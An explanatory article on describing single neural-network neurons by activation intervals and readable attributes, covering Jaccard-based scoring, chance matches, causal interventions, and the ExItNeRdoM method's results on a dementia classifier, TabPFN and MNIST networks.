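# Explaining single neurons by their activation intervals and human-readable attributes

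## Neurons, activation intervals, attributes and formulas

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a patient's record, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small units called neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the outputs are accurate enough. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron will do, so researchers have to work that out after training. One approach within interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, is to record a neuron's output on many inputs and then look for a readable description of the inputs that produce outputs in a certain range.

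A wrong description of a neuron can cause harm. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine someone explaining a chest X-ray model's pneumonia prediction by pointing to a neuron described as detecting lung opacity. If the neuron actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its films, the explanation could lead a clinician to the wrong treatment.

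### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example. The previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is −3.018 and its activation is 0.

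The activation function determines which activation intervals are possible. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron's activations are either zero or positive, with no upper limit. An input that fell just short of activating the neuron has the same activation as one that fell far short. Another common function, tanh, maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1, so 0.666 becomes 0.58 and −3.018 becomes −0.995. A tanh neuron therefore also has a strongly negative interval, which may have its own attributes. "Inactive" has no obvious meaning for a tanh neuron, since zero is only the middle of its range.

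Within these limits, the researcher chooses the bounds. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) counted every activation above 0 for ReLU neurons in a language network, which is also the example in the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). For an image network, Mu and Andreas set a separate threshold for each neuron so that only the highest 0.5 percent of its activations counted. A description of that top interval leaves out the other 99.5 percent, and *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) criticises the earlier literature for describing only the highest activations. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the more general condition that the activation lies between a lower bound τ₁ and an upper bound τ₂.

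What counts as an input varies. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, a neuron applies the same weights at every position of the image and produces a map of activations. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position. In a language model, a neuron has one activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the definitions below, "input" can therefore mean a patient, a whole image, one pixel or one token.

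### Attributes, formulas and the overlap between them

A probing dataset is a collection of inputs with known attributes, on which a researcher records a network's activations. It can differ from the network's training data. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses the term "activation distribution" for the set of values that one neuron takes on the probing dataset.

Mu and Andreas treat an attribute as a function that returns 1 if an input has the attribute and 0 if not. "Contains water" is already true or false of each input, but a numerical attribute such as a test score needs bounds first, for example "between 1 and 10". A formula is a single attribute or is built from shorter formulas with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

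The support of a condition is the set of inputs for which it is true. Write I for the support of the interval condition and F for the support of the formula, with vertical bars for the number of inputs in a set. Three scores compare them:

- Jaccard index = |I ∩ F| / |I ∪ F|, the inputs in both supports divided by the inputs in at least one
- precision = |I ∩ F| / |F|, the share of the formula's inputs that put the neuron in the interval
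- recall = |I ∩ F| / |I|, the share of the interval's inputs for which the formula is true

Image researchers usually call the Jaccard index intersection over union, or IoU. *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models* (Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber, 2025) takes the index from a branch of data mining that looks for redescriptions. A redescription consists of two or more conditions, over separate sets of attributes, that hold for nearly the same inputs. In the paper, one condition gives intervals for neurons and another gives, for example, intervals for medical tests.

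Suppose a probing dataset has ten inputs, and the neuron's activation is in the chosen interval for inputs 1 to 4. Attribute A is true of inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5, attribute B only of input 4, and attribute C only of input 5.

| Formula | True of inputs | Jaccard index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| A OR B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| (A OR B) AND NOT C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

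Adding OR B includes input 4, which A missed. Adding AND NOT C excludes input 5, a false match. Inputs 6 to 10 don't affect any of the scores, and adding more inputs like them wouldn't either. This is useful when the interval and the attribute are both rare, because the many inputs that have neither can't inflate the scores.

A bad description can easily score well on precision or recall alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six animal pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active for the dogs and the cat. "Animal" is far too broad but has a recall of 1 and a Jaccard index of 1/2, while "dog" is too narrow but has a precision of 1 and a Jaccard index of 2/3. Only "pet" has a Jaccard index of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues also note that the literature uses the two terms inconsistently. Some papers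 measure how well the neuron detects the attribute, which swaps precision and recall. The definitions above use the formula to predict the neuron's activity.

### Why a long formula can fit a few inputs by chance

The perfect score in the ten-input example deserves little trust, since B was included because of a single input and C because of another. Any other attribute that is true of input 5 and false of the first four would have fit the data as well as C.

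La Rosa and Gilpin give an expression for the number of formulas that join up to n different attributes from left to right. With V attributes and c connectives, there are V formulas of length one, c·V·(V−1) of length two, c²·V·(V−1)·(V−2) of length three, and so on. For 20 attributes and the three connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, that makes 20 + 1,140 + 61,560 = 62,720 formulas of up to three attributes. Ten inputs have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible supports, so many of these formulas must share the same support.

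Now suppose all 20 attributes are random, each true or false of each input with equal probability. About 25 of the 62,720 formulas should still be true of inputs 1 to 4 and no others, or about 14 after merging those that differ only in the order of their attributes. With a hundred inputs, forty of them in the interval, the expected number of perfect matches falls below 10⁻²⁵. Chance could therefore easily produce a perfect match on ten inputs, but is very unlikely to produce one on a hundred.

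A rising score is weak evidence for a similar reason. Mu and Andreas found that the Jaccard index rises as they allow longer formulas. Some of this increase is guaranteed, because a full search over longer formulas includes the shorter ones and so cannot do worse on the same inputs.

A significance test helps only partly. Mihelčić and colleagues calculate the probability that two unrelated conditions, each as common as the observed ones, would overlap on at least as many inputs. In the ten-input example, each condition is true of 4/10 of the inputs, so a given input satisfies both with probability 0.16. The chance of four or more such inputs is about 0.06, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold even though the fit is perfect. The calculation also treats the formula as if it had been picked in advance, so it doesn't correct for the thousands of rejected candidates.

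Yan and colleagues do make that allowance, by proving a bound on the gap between a description's score on the probing dataset and its true score over all inputs of that kind. The bound holds for every candidate at once. For the Jaccard index, with 95 percent confidence, it is √(ln(40·K) / 2m), where K is the number of candidate descriptions and m is the number of inputs in at least one of the two supports. With 62,720 candidates and m = 4, the bound is 1.36, which is useless because the score cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 740 such inputs.

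The number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of K, so large vocabularies raise it less than one might expect. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 attributes for their image network, which allows about 12 billion formulas of length three. The same bound requires about 1,350 inputs for these formulas and about 4,200 for formulas of length ten. Probing datasets are often larger than that. However, the proof assumes that inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels of one image are not. It also covers only the score of the whole formula, so a formula can have a solid score while its last clause rests on a handful of inputs.

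In a well-known 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions on display, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, including plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. It recommends running the same search on a randomised network and comparing the scores. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend a precaution that takes less computation, finding the description on one set of inputs and scoring it on another.

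### Three claims that a description can make

"This neuron is in its top interval for years between 2000 and 2003" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The first claim is that inputs for which the formula is true put the neuron in the given interval. Precision measures how often this holds. The natural test is to collect new inputs that satisfy the formula and record the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of years, where a sentence containing "2001" that leaves the neuron inactive counts against the claim.

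The second claim is that the neuron is in this interval only for these inputs. Recall measures how well this claim holds, and the search now goes from activations to inputs. Huang and colleagues search a large body of text for whatever activates the neuron and check whether the description covers it. If "pizza" activates the neuron, the claim is false. No finite search can prove this claim, and a narrow probing dataset may lack the exceptions. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Toward Transparent AI* that such methods are limited by the variety of the data and the quality of the labels.

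People easily confuse these two claims when they look at a neuron's strongest examples. If the twenty images with the highest activations all show dogs, that supports the second claim for the top interval but not the first claim, since thousands of other dog pictures may leave the neuron inactive.

The second claim most often fails for a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated attributes. A description that names only one of them can have high precision and low recall. A formula can add the others with OR, but an OR doesn't always mean the neuron is polysemantic, because "water OR river" joins two names for much the same thing. A person still has to judge whether the attributes are unrelated. One proposed reason for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more attributes than it has neurons.

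The third claim is that the network uses the neuron to represent this attribute. Even a perfect Jaccard index cannot establish this, because a neuron's activation might follow an attribute closely while later layers do not use it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the information encoded in neurons is not the same as the information the model uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explained in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that, in terms of causal inference, a description that predicts activations is evidence of an association, while a claim about effects needs an intervention.

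In an intervention, researchers change a neuron's activation and observe the effect on the network's output. The simplest kind, ablation, usually sets the activation to zero. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a scene classifier in which removing a single neuron for snow lowered the accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. This supports the neuron's description, because a neuron that detects snow should help the network recognize ski resorts. However, setting a neuron to zero on every input tests all its intervals together. To test a claim about one interval, researchers have to change only the activations in that interval.

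Huang and colleagues use a more specific intervention. They give a language model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace one neuron's activation with the value it had when the prompt contained a different year. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to match the other prompt. A neuron that only helps produce fluent text would fail this test, even though ablating it might well disturb the answer.

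Even a successful intervention does not fully support the third claim. Joshi and colleagues would accept that changing this activation changes the output under the tested conditions, but not that the neuron is *the* mechanism. In the experiments in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a few neurons from a selected group were usually enough to shift the output, and in many cases two non-overlapping subsets of the group could each do so. An ablation may also have no visible effect because other parts of the network compensate, so a null result does not show that the neuron contributed nothing.

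Controls matter as much here as in the search for formulas. One group of neurons in the same experiments had a larger effect than randomly chosen neurons, but showed no sign of carrying anything specific to the questions under test. The paper therefore recommends a control matched in content as well as a random one. For example, one could compare a supposed "year" neuron with neurons that respond to other numbers.

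## A dementia classifier: neurons described by patients' test scores

Researchers wrote rules for groups of a neuron's activations as early as the 1990s. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, trained a small network on 1,000 artificial records of people's age, salary and other attributes. They removed all but 17 of its 386 connections, which left three hidden tanh neurons. They sorted each neuron's activations into two or three clusters, replaced every activation with a fixed value for its cluster and checked that the network still classified accurately. They then wrote rules for the clusters. One neuron, for example, takes the value 1 for people who earn at least 100,000 or are at least 40 years old, and 0 for everyone else. Together the rules were equivalent to the formula that had generated the labels. Lu and colleagues could aim for exact rules because each remaining neuron had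 at most five binary inputs, so they could go through the possible cases.

Mihelčić and colleagues apply a similar idea to real patients, for whom exact rules can't be expected. Their network uses data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which collects brain scans, laboratory measurements and cognitive test results. It sorts people into five diagnostic groups: cognitively normal, significant memory concern, early mild cognitive impairment, late mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 24 neurons, and one output for each group. They describe the 24 neurons of the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, using activations recorded for 275 test patients whose data they had not used in training. In a related experiment, twenty networks with the same layer sizes classified between 66.1 and 70.5 percent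 of the test patients correctly.

### Redescription mining

The method comes from redescription mining, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2004 and which was originally unrelated to neural networks. *A framework for redescription set construction* (Mihelčić, Džeroski and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from geography. One condition is a set of ranges for temperature and rainfall in June and July, and the other is that polar bears live in the location. Both conditions are true of 34 locations in Europe, with a Jaccard index of 0.895. The algorithm looks for any group of locations that both sets of attributes can pick out, without treating either condition as a target for the other to predict.

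Mihelčić, Šimić and colleagues (2017) had already used the same approach on ADNI patients without a network. In *Using redescription mining to relate clinical and biological characteristics*, they paired conditions on brain measurements, blood tests and genes with conditions on cognitive tests. For the neurons, one set of attributes describes the patients and the other consists of the 24 activations. Mihelčić and colleagues don't use the diagnoses in the search, only afterwards to see what sort of patients a description picks out.

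### How ExItNeRdoM finds descriptions

The algorithm is called ExItNeRdoM, short for "explaining and interpreting (deep) neural models using redescription mining". It takes one neuron at a time and first divides the range of its activations into bins of equal width. The Freedman-Diaconis rule, a standard rule for drawing histograms, sets the width:

width = 2 · IQR / ∛n

Here n is the number of patients and IQR is the interquartile range, the range spanned by the middle half of the neuron's activations. With 275 patients, the cube root of n is about 6.5, so each bin is about 0.31 times as wide as the interquartile range. An interquartile range of 1.6, for example, gives bins about 0.49 wide.

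Mihelčić and colleagues avoid bins with equal numbers of patients because several rare types of patient could end up in the same bin. Bins of equal width may contain few patients at the top of the activation range, so the algorithm can merge them there. In either case, the bounds depend only on how the activations are distributed. Lu and colleagues tested their clusters by running the network with the simplified activations, but ExItNeRdoM has no such step, so a boundary between two bins need not correspond to any change in what the network does.

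ExItNeRdoM then trains a predictive clustering tree to predict, from a patient's attributes, which bin contains the neuron's activation. Like other decision trees, it splits the patients on one attribute at a time, choosing each threshold so that the patients in each resulting group are as similar as possible in their bins. The algorithm can also train a few extra trees on random subsets of the attributes to make the candidates more varied.

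Each path from the top of a tree to one of its nodes becomes a rule. Suppose a tree first separates patients with a dementia score below 1 from the rest, and then divides the low scorers by how many memory complaints they have. This gives four rules:

- score below 1
- score of at least 1
- score below 1 AND few complaints
- score below 1 AND many complaints

A rule from the middle of a tree is shorter and covers more patients than the rules below it, so one tree gives both general and specific candidate rules.

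ExItNeRdoM then pairs the bins with the rules and calculates a Jaccard index for each pair. In the ADNI experiment it kept a pair if the index was at least 0.3, the p-value was at most 0.01, and the bin and the rule both held for at least 10 and at most 220 patients (80 percent of the total).

A Jaccard index of 0.3 is a low bar. Take two unrelated conditions that are each true of half the patients. On average, a quarter of the patients satisfy both and three quarters satisfy at least one, so the expected index is already about one third. *A framework for redescription set construction* gives this as the reason for calculating a p-value as well: conditions that cover many patients overlap a great deal even if they have nothing to do with each other. If s patients satisfy both conditions, and the conditions are true of shares p₁ and p₂ of all n patients, the p-value is

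p = Σ C(n, k) · (p₁p₂)ᵏ · (1 − p₁p₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = s to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of n. For two conditions that each cover half of 275 patients, the expected overlap is 69 patients. A p-value of 0.01 takes an overlap of about 86, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.46. For common conditions the p-value is therefore the stricter of the two requirements. For rare ones it is the other way round.

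The algorithm next tries to improve a pair by joining bins with OR. Mihelčić and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up neuron whose activation is between 0.2 and 0.7 when the weather is sunny. The algorithm may add "or between 0.8 and 0.9" if doing so does not lower the Jaccard index. This helps describe a neuron that responds to the same attribute at two separate levels of activation. On the ADNI data, however, they allowed only AND, to keep the descriptions easy to check against medical knowledge.

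Finally, ExItNeRdoM runs a second search for groups of neurons that include the one under study. It alternates between the patients' attributes and the neurons' activations. For each rule about the attributes, it marks the patients who satisfy the rule and trains a tree on the activations to predict these marks. The paths of this tree, which are conditions on several neurons at once, become the targets for a new tree on the attributes. The algorithm keeps only pairs in which the chosen neuron appears.

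One group found by the search consists of neurons 8, 21 and 23. When the activations of all three fall within certain intervals, the patient tends to meet five conditions: moderate scores on two cognitive tests, some difficulty with everyday tasks, a certain range of brain glucose use, and a rating for organisation between 1 and 2.5. Twelve patients fit both the activation intervals and the five conditions, and 16 fit at least one of these two descriptions, so the Jaccard index is 0.75. Of these 16, eight had a diagnosis of early mild cognitive impairment, seven of late mild cognitive impairment and one of Alzheimer's disease.

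ExItNeRdoM took the alternating search from an older algorithm, CLUS-RM, which Mihelčić, Džeroski and colleagues (2017) extended in *Redescription mining augmented with random forest of multi-target predictive clustering trees*. CLUS-RM starts by making an artificial copy of the data, with values shuffled between rows, and training a first tree to tell real rows from artificial ones. The two kinds of rows differ only in how their attribute values are combined, so the tree's rules capture combinations that occur in the real data. This procedure doesn't guarantee a description for each neuron, so ExItNeRdoM starts from one neuron's bins instead.

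The change made a clear difference on the ADNI network:

| Algorithm | Descriptions | Neurons described alone | Neurons described in groups | Average Jaccard index | Descriptions with an index of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExItNeRdoM | 295 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 0.66 | 81 |
| A general version of CLUS-RM | 41 | 4 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 0.66 | 15 |
| ReReMi, another redescription algorithm | 29 | 9 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 0.94 | 29 |

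ReReMi produces far fewer descriptions, but they fit much better on average. ExItNeRdoM is the better choice for learning what a particular neuron does, though someone who wants a few reliable facts about the layer might prefer ReReMi. Mihelčić and colleagues don't explain why six neurons have no description. Those neurons might respond to combinations that the attributes can't express, or have nearly the same activation for everyone.

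### Neuron 9

Neuron 9 has one description for low activations and another for high ones, and both use the Clinical Dementia Rating. *The iADRS as an integrated measure of cognition and function* explains that, for this rating, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well. The clinician then rates six areas, such as memory and orientation, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The "sum of boxes" is the total of the six ratings, so it ranges from 0 to 18. A sum of 0 is normal, and sums from 4.5 to 9 indicate mild dementia.

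According to Mihelčić and colleagues, neuron 9's activation is between 0 and 0.485 if and only if the sum of boxes is between 1 and 10. Both conditions are true of 125 patients, and the Jaccard index is 0.828. Dividing 125 by 0.828 gives 151 patients who satisfy at least one condition, so about 26 patients are exceptions. Some have a low activation but a score below 1, and others have a score of at least 1 but an activation above 0.485.

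The paper doesn't say how the 26 exceptions divide between these two types, but even if all were of one type, precision and recall would both be at least 125/151, or 0.83. The other 124 patients satisfy neither condition. Knowing only whether a patient's score is at least 1, one could correctly say for about 90 percent of the patients whether neuron 9's activation is in the interval.

Two of the four bounds exclude little. The highest sum of boxes in the ADNI data that Mihelčić, Šimić and colleagues analysed in 2017 was 10, and none of the published intervals for this layer goes below zero. In effect, the description matches an activation below about 0.49 to a score of at least 1.

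At the other end of the range, an activation between 1.32 and 3.3 corresponds to a sum of boxes of exactly 0 and a memory rating between 1 and 1.6. The memory rating comes from the patient's study partner, someone in frequent contact with the patient who can judge how well they cope in daily life. A low rating means few memory complaints. Among the test patients, 72 satisfy both the activation interval and the score conditions. The Jaccard index is 0.78, which implies that about 20 others satisfy only one of the two.

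Mihelčić and colleagues then checked this description on the patients whose data had trained the network. Both sides of it hold for 122 patients, and the Jaccard index is 0.63. Of these patients, 94 had the diagnosis "cognitively normal", 28 had "significant memory concern", and none had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease.

So neuron 9 is most active for healthy people and nearly inactive for impaired ones. The two descriptions are not independent findings, because any neuron that separates two groups will have one group at each end of its range. "Score below 1" describes activations above 0.485 with a Jaccard index of 124/150, or 0.83, about as well as "score of at least 1" describes those below. The high interval's description adds the study partner's rating and a stricter condition on the score. Of the 124 patients with a score below 1 and an activation above 0.485, 72 meet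 this stricter description. The other 52 have a score of 0.5, more memory complaints or an activation between the two intervals, a range for which Mihelčić and colleagues show no description.

They list three further descriptions from this layer, all of them for groups of neurons and all of them using the sum of boxes:

| Activation intervals | Matching condition | Jaccard index: test patients | Jaccard index: training patients | Diagnoses of the training patients who satisfy both |
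|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 9: 1.32 to 3.3 | Sum of boxes 0 AND partner's memory rating 1 to 1.6 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 94 normal, 28 memory concern |
| Neuron 21: 1.4 to 3.1 AND neuron 2: 5.25 to 13.97 | Sum of boxes 4 to 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 63 Alzheimer's, 4 late impairment |
| Neuron 4: 0 to 0.55 AND neuron 0: 1.5 to 13.4 | Sum of boxes 2.5 to 10 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 98 Alzheimer's, 16 late impairment, 3 early impairment |
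| Neuron 21: 0 to 1.6 AND neuron 20: 0 AND neuron 4: 1.26 to 3.76 AND neuron 2: 0 to 2.7 | Sum of boxes 0 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 111 normal, 62 memory concern, 35 early impairment, 7 late impairment |

Neurons 2, 4 and 21 each appear in two rows, with one interval for healthier patients and another for more impaired ones. Neuron 21's intervals overlap slightly, between 1.4 and 1.6, and in that range only the other neurons in the formula distinguish the two groups. Many neurons in this layer seem to track the severity of the disease, some activating more as it worsens and others less. A description of only the highest activations would, for example, link neuron 9 to health but omit that it barely activates for impaired patients.

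### Does "if and only if" hold?

About 26 patients break the rule for low activations, so it isn't literally an equivalence. Mihelčić and colleagues explain that a Jaccard index below 1 means the equivalence has exceptions, but calling the rule an equivalence still overstates how well the two conditions match. For neuron 9's high interval on the training patients, the index is 0.63, which means that more than a third of the patients who meet at least one condition don't meet the other.

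A more serious difficulty is that the sum of boxes is close to being the diagnosis that the network has to predict. According to *A cross-sectional study of explainable machine learning in Alzheimer's disease*, ADNI's enrollment criteria required an overall Clinical Dementia Rating of 0 for healthy participants, 0.5 for those with mild cognitive impairment, and 0.5 or 1 for those with Alzheimer's disease. The overall rating and the sum of boxes come from the same six ratings. *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers* (2026) calls this problem "label circularity". Clinicians use the sum of boxes and two other tests to make the diagnoses, so a model that predicts the diagnoses from these tests partly recovers its own labels.

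This makes the diagnosis counts for neuron 9 weaker evidence of what the neuron does. All 122 training patients in the group have a sum of boxes of 0, and under the enrolment criteria, somebody with that score could hardly have entered the study with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Such patients are therefore absent almost entirely because of the condition on the score, and the counts would be much the same for a neuron with random activations. Mihelčić and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the functions of their three-neuron group "can be definitely confirmed by analysing the distribution of target labels". Counts of all patients with an activation in the interval, whatever their score, would be more informative.

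Because the score and the diagnosis are so closely correlated, the data also can't show which of them neuron 9 follows. The neuron might respond to the sum of boxes itself, which is probably one of the network's 33 inputs. Or it might combine several tests into a general estimate of health, which matches the sum of boxes because all the tests agree. One could distinguish these possibilities by changing only the sum of boxes in a patient's record and checking whether the activation changes. One could also test whether the network uses the neuron by raising its activation for an impaired patient and checking whether the predicted diagnosis becomes healthier. Mihelčić and colleagues do neither, so the claim that the network uses neuron 9 to represent the score remains untested.

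The p-value is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it doesn't account for the number of pairs that ExItNeRdoM tried. If the algorithm compared 10,000 pairs of unrelated conditions, around 100 could pass the 0.01 threshold by chance. *Redescription mining augmented with random forest of multi-target predictive clustering trees* calls the estimate optimistic because the formula assumes that all patients are equally likely to end up in a group, which is often untrue.

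For neuron 9's low interval, the number of candidates makes little difference. With 275 patients and an overlap of 125, the formula gives a p-value on the order of 10⁻¹³. Multiplying this by a million to correct for a million candidates raises it only to about 10⁻⁷. But the p-value tests the hypothesis that the neuron has no relation to the dementia score, which is implausible from the start. In a network trained to recognise dementia, we would expect most neurons in the last hidden layer to have some relation to such a score. Rejecting the hypothesis therefore does not show that "score of at least 1" is the right description.

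The bound from Yan and colleagues is more useful here. With 151 patients who satisfy at least one condition and a million candidates, the observed Jaccard index differs from the true one by at most 0.24 with 95 percent confidence, so the true index for neuron 9's low interval would be at least 0.58. With only 16 patients, as for the group of neurons 8, 21 and 23, the difference could be 0.74, so the true index could be close to zero even if the observed one is 0.75. These figures are only a rough guide, because the proof assumes that the candidates are fixed in advance, and ExItNeRdoM derives its bins from the data. Still, the contrast between one attribute on 151 patients and five attributes on 16 is large enough to hold despite this.

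To guard against chance matches, Mihelčić and colleagues evaluate the descriptions again on different patients. They reverse the usual order by searching for descriptions on the test patients, to avoid distortion from the training process, and then calculating the Jaccard index on the training patients. If the index doesn't drop much, they conclude that the description captures a real association. In the table above, the index falls for three of the four descriptions and rises for one.

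This is good evidence that the associations are more than accidents of the 275 test patients, but poor evidence of how well a typical description holds up, because Mihelčić and colleagues selected the examples partly by their results on the training patients. A description needed an index above 0.6 on those patients to be included in the table. Neuron 9's high interval, at 0.63, only just qualified, and a description that had fallen to 0.55 would be missing. Of the 295 descriptions, 38 passed this filter and several others, including a requirement that the patients' diagnoses be fairly uniform. We don't know how many of the rest failed because their index dropped. The paper gives no training-patient index for neuron 9's low interval.

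The fall from 0.78 to 0.63 is also larger than sampling variation would normally produce. Part of the original fit probably came from choosing bounds that happened to suit the test patients. However, the network was trained on the other group, so its activations may behave differently there. Testing the bounds on a third group of patients, used in neither the training nor the search, would separate the two explanations. The next section covers the paper's comparison with untrained networks, which tests whether such matches require training.

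In another experiment on ADNI data, Mihelčić and colleagues tested whether descriptions of this kind together explain the whole network. They selected a set of descriptions that covered all the patients and used it to predict the network's output. The average fidelity, which measures how well these predictions agree with the network's own, was 0.43, and it rose to 0.48 after they dropped the long and complicated conditions on the first hidden layer. ECLAIRE, a method designed for extracting rules from networks, reached 0.56, although the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. In the published example, the search found no description for patients with significant memory concern because there were too few of them. Lu and colleagues had recovered the full rule behind their artificial data, but on real patients with five overlapping diagnoses, descriptions that each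 fit a group reasonably well still miss much of what the network does.

### Neurons that track diagnosis codes in a larger model

The ADNI network is a favourable case because the layer is small and right before the output, and the attribute nearly defines the target. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) studies a harder case, TabPFN, a large network pretrained to make predictions from many kinds of tables. In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one thing, such as one's grandmother.

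Knauer and Rodner gave TabPFN data from visits to a hospital's emergency department, including vital signs, medical history and the patient's main complaint. The model had to predict one of four outcomes, such as whether the patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. They then checked whether the activations of each of its 2,304 neurons (192 in each of 12 layers) tracked a particular diagnosis code from the International Classification of Diseases, although TabPFN did not have to predict these codes.

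They used mutual information instead of activation intervals. For each pair of a neuron and a code, they calculated how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the code. They then ranked the neurons for each code by this amount and converted each rank into a "surprisal", the negative logarithm of the share of neurons that did at least as well. The best neuron for a code gets the maximum surprisal, log 2,304 = 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the neuron stands out for that code and no other.

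Most neurons stood out for no code. For each of the four tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity:

| Task | Code | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
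| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Only the pairs for intensive care and for admission were statistically significant. Even the most selective neuron had a surprisal of only 6.13, which means that five of the 2,304 neurons, including this one, carried at least as much information about congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells, only some moderately selective neurons.

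They correct their p-values for the search, which the ADNI analysis does not do. They multiply each p-value by twice the number of neuron-code pairs, because there are two measures for each pair. They acknowledge that other assumptions remain doubtful. The test treats neurons and codes as independent of one another, but neurons depend on earlier layers and diagnoses often occur together.

The low yield in TabPFN is compatible with the ADNI result, where 18 of 24 neurons were described, because the two studies set different requirements. ExItNeRdoM accepts a description that fits well enough, even if other attributes fit equally well. Selectivity penalises a neuron for every other code it tracks. Neuron 9 might score low on selectivity, since patients with a high sum of boxes also tend to do poorly on memory tests and everyday tasks, and its activation would track all of these. A Jaccard index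 of 0.83 shows that the dementia score describes neuron 9's low activations well, but not whether a different test score would describe them equally well.

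## Digit, object and news classifiers: single neurons compared with groups

The inputs of the small ADNI network are test results that a clinician can read, but images don't come with such a list of attributes. For most of their image networks, Mihelčić and colleagues therefore replace the attributes with the neurons of other networks that receive the same images. ExItNeRdoM then searches for activation intervals in one network that hold for nearly the same images as intervals in another. Such a match contains no readable attribute, so researchers have to interpret it afterwards using the images' labels.

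### One neuron in one network, five in another

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Mihelčić and colleagues trained three convolutional networks of different depths on it, each with 256 neurons in the penultimate layer. All three classify about 99 percent of the test images correctly. One of the closest matches between them has these three conditions:

- Network 1: the activation of neuron 140 is outside the interval from −9.72 to 0.4.
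- Network 2: the activations of neurons 9, 157, 181, 203 and 234 are each within a certain interval, such as 0.79 to 2.88 for neuron 234.
- Network 3: five neurons are within certain intervals, OR three neurons are, OR two neurons are.

The lower bound of −9.72 is probably just the lowest recorded activation, because ExItNeRdoM uses NOT to join all the bins except the lowest one. The first condition effectively requires neuron 140's activation to be above 0.4.

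For three conditions, the Jaccard index is the number of images that satisfy all of them divided by the number that satisfy at least one. This index is 0.97 on the test images and 0.95 on the training images. Of the 6,384 training images that satisfy all three conditions, 6,382 show a 1 and two show an 8.

These counts cover only the images on which three networks agree, so they could make neuron 140 look more selective than it is, but the difference here is small. An index of 0.95 implies that about 6,720 training images satisfy at least one network's condition. Even if neuron 140's condition held for all of them and none of the images on which the networks disagree showed a 1, about 95 percent of its images would still be ones. MNIST's training set has 6,742 ones, so the condition also holds for at least 95 percent of them. It is therefore reasonable to describe a single neuron for the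 digit 1 in the first network.

The match is less informative about how the networks are related. Mihelčić and colleagues write that it "proves" the three sets of neurons have an identical function. But all three networks recognise nearly every 1, so any condition that picks out the 1s in one network will match any such condition in another. The index would be just as high if one network detected a vertical stroke and another the absence of curves.

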